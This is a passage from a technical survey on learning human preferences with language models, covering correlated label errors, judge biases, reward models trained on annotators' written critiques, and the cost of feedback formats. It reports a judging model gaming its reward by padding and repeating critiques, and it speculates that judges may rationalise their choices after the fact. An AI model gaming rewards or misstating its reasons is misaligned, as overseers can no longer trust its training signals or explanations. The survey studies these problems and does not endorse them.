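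Those models are more than a year old, but *VCIFBench* (2026), which uses instructions about videos, found similar behaviour. Only 60 of 1,000 responses pointed out that the demands were incompatible. The paper also examined how models settled conflicts between demands to do something and demands not to, and 23 of 25 responses followed the demand to do something. If translator models behave the same way, they would tend to follow "find the most accurate model" over "nothing above 200 milliseconds", and the engineer would get D.

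If the system resolves a conflict between two of the person's statements without asking, the person can catch this by reading the summary, where one of the statements will be missing. Another clue is a group of labels that reverse from one round to the next when the system hasn't asked about the change.

### Why labels that agree can all be wrong

A translator model that misreads a sentence can make the same mistake in every label that depends on it, and those labels will still be consistent with each other. Consistency is therefore evidence against careless mistakes but not against a misunderstanding. The rule "faster is always better", for example, gives a complete order with no cycles, and the same order every time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two measures of a language model's consistency: how much its verdicts change when two answers swap places,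 and how many verdicts would have to change to remove all contradictions. A translator that always preferred the faster model would score perfectly on both.

The response model makes the problem worse. Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for errors in their labels and rely on a probit response model to absorb them. This works for scattered errors, because other labels contradict them. But the model treats each label's error as independent of the others, and when one misreading produces many labels, those labels support each other. The system also estimates the noise level from the labels, so the more they agree, the more reliable they appear.

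A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the system considers the correct reading and "faster is always better" equally likely, and expects each label to be right 85 percent of the time, about the rate for LILO's first round. The two readings disagree on C against B and on C against A. If both labels favour C and the system treats them as independent, the odds in favour of the wrong reading are

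(0.85/0.15)² ≈ 32 to 1,

which is a probability of 97 percent. Ten such labels would raise the odds to about 34 million to 1. But if all ten come from one reading of one sentence, they are a single piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 85 percent.

Real labels probably fall between these extremes, since some mistakes are shared and others aren't. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If the errors in *n* labels have a correlation of ρ with each other, the labels are worth about

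*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 64 labels that LILO can produce in a round are worth about 9. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 2.

This argument follows from how the method works, and there seems to be no direct test of it. Kobalczyk and colleagues report how many labels were correct on average, but not whether the wrong ones came from the same misreadings. The labels became more accurate as the conversation went on, so later answers may have cleared up some early misunderstandings. That can happen only when a misunderstanding leads to something the person objects to. If the system treats faster as always better, it will soon propose very fast and inaccurate models, and the engineer will complain, but wrongly ruling out everything above 200 milliseconds will cause no such complaint.

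Indirect evidence suggests that independence is a poor assumption for language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

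If a model had one underlying order and made independent errors, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it picks A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

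Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several orders, each consistent in itself. A mixture of orders often predicted new choices better than a single order did. If a translator model also switches, labels produced together might all reflect one order on one occasion and a different order on the next. The mixture doesn't explain everything, because it found only one order for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, although that model's choices violated the condition too. The study also concerned the models' own judgements, not their reading of someone else's preferences.

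### Biases in the comparison itself

A translator model can interpret the engineer correctly and still apply that interpretation badly when it compares two outcomes. Researchers have studied this step mostly in language models that judge the quality of written answers.

One common bias is to favor an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. The usual precaution is to ask twice with the positions swapped and record a tie if the verdict changes. A translator that has to name a winner and sees each pair only once can't do this, so it records a choice caused by position as the person's preference.

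*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) swapped the positions in this way and looked for contradictions in small sets of answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 11.7 percent of sets of four and 24.3 percent of sets of five. Most contradictions involved ties, with the judge calling A equal to both B and C but not calling B and C equal. That isn't always a mistake. If the engineer can't notice differences smaller than 1.5 points, A will seem equal to both B and C, and B will still seem better than C.

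The same study checked scores from 1 to 5 against direct comparisons. The two conflicted in 23 percent of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28 percent for GPT-4o, counting pairs that had equal scores but a clear winner in the direct comparison. The researchers reduced these rates to 15 and 23 percent by using a 100-point scale and averaging over all the scores to which the model assigned some probability. Coarse scales therefore explain part of the mismatch, much as ties explained most of the disagreement between formats in Bansal and colleagues' study of people.

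When comparisons and ratings disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which format is right. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) approached that question in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by changing features that shouldn't matter. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone. The rewritten answer became the winner about 35 percent of the time when language models compared the answers directly, and about 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately.

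The researchers also made pairs in which both answers followed all the instructions equally well. Four judge models gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but called them a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons. Comparing answers directly seems to push a model to find a difference, even one that doesn't matter, such as tone or length.

Some of the 35 percent may be legitimate, since a capable rewriting model can make an answer clearer without changing its facts. The judges were also open models from 2024 or earlier. But both formats used the same rewritten answers, so the gap between 35 and 9 percent is good evidence that comparisons were easier to sway than ratings.

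This appears to contradict Kobalczyk and colleagues, who got better results from pairwise labels than from direct scores. The two findings are compatible if comparing makes a model more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not. Nearly all of LILO's outcomes were short lists of measurements, in which most differences affected the true utility and there was no tone to affect the model's judgment. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant differences. Pairwise labels are therefore a reasonable choice when the outcomes are measurements such as accuracy and delay. When they are letters, summaries or advice, a system that uses pairwise labels risks learning the translator model's stylistic biases.

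### Overlooking what the person asked for

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) shows how far a judge's preferences can differ from what a user wanted fixed. A language model planted errors of four kinds in answers to 500 difficult questions, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command that should delete inactive users' accounts would delete everyone's. Another model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the problem and once without any feedback.

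Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 percent without it. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, it chose the one made without feedback in 37.8 percent of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2 percent, and the rest were ties.

These preferences weren't necessarily mistakes, because both revisions usually fixed the error and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. A fairer test is the 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. The judge preferred that revision just 54.6 percent of the time.

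The result depended on which model made the revisions. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the judge preferred the revisions made with feedback overall, by 51.2 to 34.3 percent. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose correctly 80.9 percent of the time. The errors Qwen failed to fix were often easy for the judge to see, but it had difficulty seeing those that Gemini 3 Flash failed to fix.

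When an answer and its copy differed only by a planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. It did worse with the revisions, which differed in many ways at once. Feedback led to more changes in content, and revising without it led to more changes in style, which the judge seems to have favored.

A model also tends to overlook the same errors when judging text as when writing it. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it picked the correct one 87.7 percent of the time for errors it had been able to fix without help, and 72.2 percent of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. A language model that both translates a person's feedback and checks the translation may therefore overlook the same mistake twice.

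The researchers repeated the test with feedback from 1,000 real conversations. When only the revision made with feedback solved the user's problem, the judge preferred it 34 percent of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54 percent for Qwen's. This evidence is weaker because a language model had to decide whether each problem was solved. Its agreement with human checkers was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

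In all of these comparisons, the judge saw the user's question and the two revisions but not the feedback. A translator model does see the feedback, so it should do better on anything the person mentioned, but on everything else it has no more information than the judge did. The study also left out feedback that reflected one user's taste, such as wanting a vegan recipe, and kept only corrections that would apply to anyone. A model may be able to work out that a command deletes the wrong accounts, but it can't infer that a particular engineer considers 20 milliseconds worth a point of accuracy.

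## Training language models on written critiques

A company that trains a chatbot usually has to please many people at once. It trains a single model on judgements from hundreds or thousands of paid annotators. Annotators often write the reasons for their choices, but the standard training method uses only the choices.

### What the standard method leaves out

Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

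Suppose an annotator prefers answer A and writes, "B gets the date of the treaty wrong, though it is easier to read." The reward model learns that A won, but not the reason or that B was easier to read. If A is also longer and more polite, this pair doesn't show which difference mattered, and the model has to infer that from other pairs. If most winners happen to be long, it may learn to reward length. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, give a similar example for scores: "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8.

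Much of the research that keeps annotators' written reasons uses one public dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared answers written by 17 language models, with three to five people judging each pair. They chose one of six verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could also reject both answers. The dataset contains 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, programming and tasks in 13 languages other than English.

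Researchers can use written feedback to train models to give feedback and act on it. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts an answer, a second comments on it and a third revises the draft. Producing more drafts, comments and revisions improved results on Arena Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Other researchers use the critiques to train better judges.

### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

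A generative reward model, or judging model, writes a short critique of two answers before it picks the winner. Developers usually reward it for picking the same winner as the annotators. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces the critique that came with it, even if the critique is wrong.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases. In one, a judging model wrote that two answers about the French Revolution were both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The annotator also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors. When judging models picked the right winner, their critiques failed to match the human's 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a small specialized judge.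 The researchers call these critiques flawed, although some may have given a good reason that the annotator had no room to mention.

Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for matching the human's reasons. GPT-5-mini reads both critiques and counts the key arguments, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice alone. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. With *H* key arguments in the human critique, *J* in the judging model's and *M* matches, the score is

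F1 = 2*M*/(*H* + *J*).

The judging model gets 0 for picking the wrong winner and 1 for picking the right one, with a bonus on top of the 1 if the F1 score between its key arguments and the human's is above 0.5. If the human made two key arguments and the model made three, one match gives an F1 of 0.4 and no bonus, while two matches give an F1 of 0.8 and the full bonus.

To check the scoring, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5-mini identified the sound ones with 86 percent accuracy when it compared them with the human critique, and with 49 percent accuracy without it. The sample is small, but the difference is large, so the human critiques contained information that GPT-5-mini couldn't supply itself.

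The judging model also learned to exploit the scoring. When the researchers rewarded only the share of human arguments it found, it listed as many arguments as possible. An F1 reward penalizes this, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critique, so the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to score repetitive critiques 0.

Of the 164,062 training pairs, 36,255 had human critiques. A second network predicted the bonus for the rest. The researchers kept retraining this network because the judging model's critiques changed during training.

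With the bonus, a judge with 7 billion parameters improved on all seven benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. The paper reports an average of 64.8 percent for the judge with the bonus, but this leaves out one of the seven benchmarks and makes the gain look almost twice as large. The researchers then used each judge to train a language model. Other language models preferred the answers of the model trained with critiques 52 percent of the time, and the other model's answers 39 percent of the time.

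GPT-5-mini can lose part of a critique's meaning when reading it. It discards points it considers minor, and if the annotator mentions a fatal error, it ignores all the annotator's other points. In that case, a judging model that finds the error and adds two more key arguments scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus. The score also becomes a yes or no, so a critique of up to 50 words adds at most one bit to each training example.

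Training also led the judging model to use "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, while its use of "unusable" rose more than that of any other word. "Unusable" may be more informative than bland praise, but people also use it for things they merely dislike, as the engineer did.

### Turning critiques into checklists

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to keep more of the critique by turning it into a checklist. They used 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques from HelpSteer3. Training works as follows:

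1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts each human critique into a list of specific claims, such as "Response B miscalculates the total".
2. A smaller model, the checklist writer, learns to produce such lists from the question and the two answers alone.
3. Another model, the verifier, checks the judging model's critique against the list and marks each claim as matched, missing or incorrect.
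4. The judging model gets 1 for the right winner plus up to 0.5 for the quality of its critique.
5. If all eight of its attempts at a pair pick the wrong winner, it revises one of them using the marked checklist, without being told which answer should win.

With *m* claims matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the quality score is

2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

One claim of each kind gives a score of 0.4. If the judging model had left out the incorrect claim, it would have scored 0.5, so making a false statement lowers the score more than saying nothing does.

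The checklist writer also learns from new pairs. It earns a reward when critiques that led to the right winner score higher on its lists. On pairs with human critiques, its lists should also rank the judging model's critiques in the same order as the human-based list does.

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained all the versions themselves, including their own run of RM-NLHF.

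| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the right winner | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over rewarding the winner alone, while RM-NLHF gained almost nothing. This weakens the case for RM-NLHF, although its original test used three times as many critiques and different base models. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Nobody else seems to have repeated the EnGRICH result yet.

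The human critiques explain only part of EnGRICH's gain. When Li and colleagues stopped training the checklist writer after it had learned from the critiques, average accuracy fell to 66.2 percent for Qwen and 66.7 percent for Gemma, about the same as rewarding the winner alone. So the checklists helped only after further training, most of it on pairs without critiques. Still, results improved as the researchers increased the number of critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the pairs the same.

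The improvement carried over to a language model trained with these judges. On a test of following exact instructions, the model scored 84.8 percent before this training, 83.7 percent after training with the judge that had learned only from winners, and 87.1 percent after training with EnGRICH.

The annotator's judgment now passes through three models before it reaches the judging model, and each can change its meaning. Even when a pair has a human critique, the verifier uses the generated checklist instead of the annotator's words. The checklist writer's instructions also require claims that can be checked against the answers. "B sounds cold to me" is harder to turn into such a claim than "B miscalculates the total", which already is one.

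The judging models' reasons still differed a great deal from people's. Li and colleagues broke the critiques into single claims and measured how much the models' claims overlapped with people's, using pairs where every model they compared had picked the right winner. EnGRICH scored 18 out of 100 with Qwen and 19 with Gemma. When trained without the reward for critique quality, it scored about 14 and 15.

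### Training on the comment itself

Luo and colleagues do without a judge's score as the training target. They train the language model to write answers that would receive a given comment. Let *x* be the question, *o* an answer and *c* a comment. The result of the training, which they call a *feedback-conditional policy*, should approximate

π(*o* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*o* | *x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*, *o*),

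where π₀ is the probability that the original model would write the answer, and *p* is the probability that the answer would receive the comment. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the original model writes a rambling answer 90 percent of the time and a clear one 10 percent of the time. A reviewer would write "correct and easy to follow" on 5 percent of the rambling answers and 45 percent of the clear ones. Rambling answers with this comment and clear answers with this comment would then each make up 4.5 percent of all answers, so a model given the comment should write the clear answer half the time instead of 10 percent of the time.

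During training, the model receives a comment followed by a question and learns to predict the answer that received the comment. Bad answers teach the model what kind of answer draws complaints. In a second stage, the model is given a favourable comment and writes new answers, a reviewer comments on them, and the model trains on the new comments. After training, users begin their prompt with the comment they would like to be able to make about the answer, followed by their question.

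Luo and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared the results with those of GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses scores. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0 percent before training, 28.8 after the first stage and 38.7 after the second, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. On general reasoning, the new method reached 47.8 percent and the best method using scores reached 47.5. These differences are too small to favour either approach, but they show that training on comments can work about as well as training on scores.

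The model learned to respond to the comments. On one mathematics benchmark, it solved 68.5 percent of the problems when given a fully positive comment and 17.1 percent when given a fully negative one. It included code in 74 percent of its answers when the comment mentioned superfluous code, compared with 23 percent when the comment was fully positive.

GPT-5-nano, rather than people, wrote all of this feedback, and the questions mostly had correct answers, so personal taste didn't matter much. The researchers still used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the favourable comments. For the first stage, they chose one right and one wrong answer to each question. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower when GPT-5-nano imitated the casual style of ordinary users instead of a professional reviewer.

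Short answers received praise for being concise, and training on that praise made the model's answers even shorter and learning unstable. The researchers removed comments about length from the favourable feedback, which solved the problem but also removed a preference that many real users have.

In this method, the language model being trained also translates the comments, and it produces no labels or checklist that anyone could inspect. If it misinterprets a comment, the mistake shows up only in its answers. The formula also rewards any answer that would draw the comment, including a wrong one that the reviewer would mistake for correct.

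### Reasons and rationalisations

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH treat an annotator's stated reasons as the right ones. But an annotator may choose based on a general impression and make up a reason afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson argued people often do. The instructions may also suggest a reason. HelpSteer3's annotators had to check whether programming answers contained enough explanatory comments, so a complaint about missing comments may reflect the instructions more than the annotator's own reaction.

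A critique can be useful for training even if the fault it names didn't decide the annotator's choice. A wrong date is a fault either way, and a judging model should learn to detect it. The improvements on benchmarks with other annotators suggest that many critiques name faults that people generally care about, but they don't show that each annotator reported their own reason correctly. Accurate reasons would matter much more for a system that serves one person, because a made-up reason would lead it to predict that person's next choice wrongly.

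An experiment could distinguish the two cases. If an annotator writes that B lost because it gave the wrong date, researchers could correct the date and show the same annotator the pair again later. If the annotator still strongly prefers A, the date was probably not the main reason. Neither the RM-NLHF paper nor the EnGRICH paper includes such a test.

The judging models may also rationalise. RM-NLHF trains models that reason at length before writing a critique, and the bonus depends only on the critique. A model could pick a winner during its reasoning and then write the critique most likely to match a human's.

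### What pooling hides

Votes on each pair of answers run from −3, for "the first answer is much better", to 3, for the second being much better. Before training, Wang, Zeng and colleagues average the three most similar votes on each pair and drop pairs where even those are far apart, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. They round the average to a whole number.

If five annotators vote −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records that the second answer is better, although two of the five preferred the first. If three annotators vote −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to 0, which looks like indifference although all three had a preference. The researchers leave out pairs with a score of 0 when they train their reward models.

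Wang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering partly explains the dataset's high agreement (0.89, where 1 is perfect). The filtering is a sensible way to remove careless votes, but it also removes the pairs on which careful people disagree.

A reward model can hide disagreement even without filtering. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer detailed answers by 2 units of utility and 40 percent prefer short ones by the same amount. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the detailed answer wins 58 percent of the comparisons, and a single reward model fitted to them estimates a gap of 0.31 units. This weak preference matches no annotator's, and a language model trained to maximize the reward model's score would give everyone detailed answers.

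Separate critiques would show why annotators disagree. One annotator might write, "A explains every step," and another, "A goes on far too long." Both think A is the longer answer, but they disagree about whether that is good. With this information, a developer could train two reward models or let users choose. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH don't use critiques this way, since both train one judging model to predict one winner. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not carry over to groups whose preferences differ by region or culture.

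A feedback-conditional policy could keep such differences, because every comment can be a separate training example. Someone who likes detail could ask for an answer that would get the comment "explains every step", and someone else could ask for one that would get "short and to the point", if training on comments about length can be made stable. But the same words can mean different things to different writers. If 90 percent of the people who write "easy to follow" are beginners, the model will learn what beginners find easy, and an expert who asks for the same thing will get an explanation suited to beginners. Luo and colleagues suggest adapting the model to each user by showing it a few examples of that person's feedback, but they haven't tested this.

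## Counting the cost and combining the formats

Every answer takes the decision maker time and mental effort. It can also take physical effort to watch, click, type or speak. Whoever runs the system pays for the language model and sometimes for the person's time. Changing the format often just shifts the work elsewhere. For example, a student can describe their preferences once, but a language model may then have to answer 300 questions on the student's behalf.

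### Ten people and three formats

Physical effort matters most to people who find it hard to move. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested three formats at the University of Pittsburgh with ten adults whose partial or complete paralysis limited the use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing.

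All ten people tried every format, in varying order. In the questionnaire, they picked a level for each setting in seven situations. In the comparison format, they chose between pairs of settings, with 153 pairs in all and a 30-minute limit. In the free-text format, they watched the task in stages and commented in speech or writing.

| Format | Average time | What people completed |
|---|---|---|
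| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Free text | 6 min 16 s | All of it, in 4 to 226 words (73 on average) |
| Comparisons | 30 min, the limit | About 41 of 153 pairs |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours.

Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload survey covering mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Free text scored better than comparisons on every scale. It also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, although it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free text than for the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was exhausted after just finishing the comparisons. Without that person, free text scored better than the questionnaire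 on those scales too.

The paper calls the reduction in workload significant but reports no significance test. If leaving out one person can reverse a result, the study is too small to rank free text against the questionnaire. The advantage over comparisons was much larger, but the comparison method was unusually demanding. It asked about every pair separately and didn't assume transitivity, so no answer could make another question unnecessary. A system that chose its pairs carefully would need fewer questions. The researchers argue that even such systems are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one.

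The study also didn't establish which format led to the best robot. A language model turned each person's comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. It did this ten times per person, and a second model picked the version with the fewest structural faults. The participants and three occupational therapists generally approved of the rules, but nobody compared them with rules from the other formats, partly because the pairwise comparisons were unfinished. The study shows that free text was much less work than exhaustive pairwise comparisons, but not that it captured people's preferences equally well.

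The questionnaire did well because there were only three settings, each with a few levels. A form like this is hard to beat when the designers already know what matters. The researchers point out, however, that someone has to write a new form for every ability the robot gains.

### Information per minute

The participants took about 44 seconds per comparison, while the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. With differences this large, knowing how much information a format yields per answer is of little use without also knowing how long each answer takes.

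Suppose the engineer needs 10 seconds to compare two models and gets 20 percent of the comparisons wrong, so each comparison provides at most 0.28 bits. Writing a sentence takes a minute. The system starts with 16 equally likely utility functions, and if the sentence is precise, the translator model finds the right one 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks another at random. The first row below shows the information per minute under these assumptions, and each other row changes one assumption.

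| Assumption | Comparing, at most (bits per minute) | Writing a precise sentence (bits per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| A comparison takes 5 seconds | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| A comparison takes 40 seconds because each model has many attributes | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| There are 10,000 possible utility functions | 1.7 | 9.9 |

If vague sentences provide no information, writing does better than comparison in the first row only when at least two thirds of the engineer's sentences are precise. With 10,000 possibilities, one precise sentence in six is enough. Both columns describe the start of a session. Later comparisons provide less information because the system runs out of evenly balanced pairs, and later sentences may repeat earlier ones.

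The number of outcomes matters too. The next table assumes that people make no mistakes, a rating takes 8 seconds, and a comparison still takes 10.

| Outcomes | Rating all of them | Finding the best by comparing | Sorting all of them by comparing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| 10 | 1 min 20 s | 1 min 30 s | 3 min 40 s |
| 50 | 6 min 40 s | 8 min 10 s | 35 min 50 s |

Writing a sentence takes the engineer a minute regardless of how many models there are, because the translator model can apply the sentence to all of them. Writing is the slowest method for someone who only wants the best of four models, but it may be the only practical one for someone with 50 models or with models that don't exist yet.

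### When to stop asking

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, score each possible question by subtracting its cost from the information they expect it to provide. The cost can include the time an answer takes, how hard the question is to understand and how many similar questions the person has already seen. They prove that a system using this score should stop asking when even the best remaining question scores below zero.

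The designer has to decide how much of the engineer's time one bit of information is worth. If a bit is worth one minute, a 10-second comparison has to provide at least 0.17 bits to justify the time it takes. With 16 candidates and a 20 percent error rate, it is worth asking the engineer to compare A with B, which provides 0.26 bits, but not C with D, which provides 0.13 bits.

Expected information also partly reflects mental effort, because it is low when the person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. They also prove that volume removal, an older selection rule that favors questions whose possible answers seem equally likely, gives the highest possible score to comparing an option with itself.

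### Why text usually comes first

A person can volunteer information, for instance by describing a goal or demonstrating a task, or can answer questions that the system chooses. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volunteered information should come first. Let ω be the unknown weights in the utility function and *D* the volunteered information. Let *q*\* be the answers to questions chosen with *D* in hand, and *q′* the answers to questions chosen without it. Then

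*I*(ω; *D*) + *I*(ω; *q*\* | *D*) ≥ *I*(ω; *D*) + *I*(ω; *q′* | *D*),

where *I* is mutual information, and the bar means "given what *D* has already revealed". The right-hand side is the total when the questions come first. The volunteered information is worth the same in either order, but it helps the system choose better questions.

The inequality always holds for a single question. For a series of questions, it also depends on the system finding a good series, which choosing the most informative question at each step doesn't guarantee.

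The theorem is about demonstrations, although the paper says it also holds for other volunteered information. Written descriptions may be an exception, because people can write better ones after seeing examples. In Li, Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, people rated their own descriptions as less complete once they had seen the test cases. It therefore makes sense to ask for a written description first and again near the end.

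Comparisons can correct a misreading only if the system still has some doubt about it. Suppose the translator model reads "over 200 is unusable" and gives an 80 percent chance that the engineer means an absolute limit and a 20 percent chance that they mean a 10-point penalty. The engineer then chooses a 99-percent model at 210 milliseconds over a 75-percent model at 20. Someone with the penalty in mind would do this about 94 percent of the time, and someone with an absolute limit might do it 5 percent of the time by mistake. The odds in favour of the penalty are now

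(0.20 × 0.94) : (0.80 × 0.05) = 4.7 to 1,

or 82 percent. If the translator had been certain of the absolute limit, no number of comparisons could have changed the estimate.

### Two systems that start with words

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses this approach to plan car routes. The user writes something like "I prefer routes that are safe and scenic", and a language model proposes several sets of weights for ten features, such as safety, speed and scenery. Weights close to these proposals start out more probable than weights far from them. The user then compares routes, and the system updates the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. It can also take in explanations, such as which kind of car the user drives.

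The researchers tested MAPLE on simulated users in route planning and a household robot task. The table shows the results after five comparisons. Accuracy is the share of new choices the system predicted correctly, and extra cost is how much the planned behaviour lost, judged by the user's true preferences.

| Method | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Robot: accuracy | Robot: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
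| Comparisons only | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| With text, read by GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| With text, read by Mistral 7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| With text, read by GPT-4o mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |

Adding text usually helped a great deal, especially when there were few comparisons. On the route task, the method without text was nearly as accurate after 30 comparisons. But on the robot task, GPT-4o mini badly misread some instructions. Using it gave slightly higher accuracy than comparisons alone, but almost three times the extra cost.

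More comparisons hardly changed the relative sizes of MAPLE's weights. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the text was nearly enough to establish them. But the same pattern would appear if the system relied on the text so heavily that 30 answers couldn't correct the weights.

MAPLE also lets people skip a comparison and say why it was too hard. A language model uses these remarks to screen later questions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the screener, the share of questions that the simulated users could answer rose from 43 to 58 percent on the route task. On the robot task, they could answer only two or three more questions out of 30. A fixed rule determined which questions were too hard for the simulated users, so we don't know how well the screening would work for people.

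A system for finding a home had much less success with words. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026), a language model interviews the user and notes hard limits, such as a maximum rent. It also either weights each feature of a home or ranks the features by importance. The system uses this to invent answers to five comparisons, then asks the user 25 real ones. In the main test, language models played the users, taking on characters such as a student, and the homes were real listings from Madrid.

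| Starting point | Pairs ranked correctly after 25 answers |
|---|---|
| Weights set by the language model | 48.8% |
| Fixed weights, the same for everyone | 60.5% |
| Weights drawn at random, guided by the language model's ranking | 61.3% |

The directly set weights did worse than guessing, which would get about 50 percent right. The 25 percent improvement in accuracy that the paper reports for the ranking is relative to those weights. Compared with the fixed weights, the gain was 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points on each accuracy figure. Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights did well because they suited most of the four characters. For instance, all four probably wanted a low rent.

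The ranking's small effect may also come from how the system used it. The published formula draws each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a larger spread for features ranked as more important. The sign of each weight is therefore random, so the invented answers are as likely to favour a high rent as a low one.

MAPLE's language models also set weights directly, and usually did well. But MAPLE differed in asking for several sets of weights and using their spread to measure uncertainty. Its simulated users also based their instructions on the same features the system had to weight, which made turning words into weights easier than in an open interview.

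### Letting a language model answer the questions

Some business schools assign course places with software that asks students to enter a value for each course and for certain combinations. Students make mistakes when entering these values, and an improved version of the software corrects some of the mistakes by asking each student to compare schedules. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that the student instead write one description, which a language model uses to answer about 300 comparisons.

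In simulations, this raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3 percent over the form alone. When the simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2 percent. The language model's answers were right only 72 percent of the time, but it answered enough comparisons to make up for the errors. Still, in 26 percent of runs the student got a worse schedule than with the form alone.

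The result depended on how the system handled errors. Without a template that made the language model reason step by step, the model's accuracy fell to 60 percent and the gain fell to 3.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 8.3 percent when the system used an ordinary training loss instead of one designed for unreliable labels.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values minimize the training loss whenever the answers are right more than half the time, but 300 such answers may not be enough to find those values. When the researchers replaced the language model with a program that made independent random mistakes, the schedule's value fell by 14 percent at 55 percent accuracy and rose by 26.5 percent at 70 percent accuracy. The real language model raised it by less, even at 72 percent accuracy. This suggests that the language model's mistakes did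 more harm because they weren't independent, although the difference is barely larger than the margin of error.

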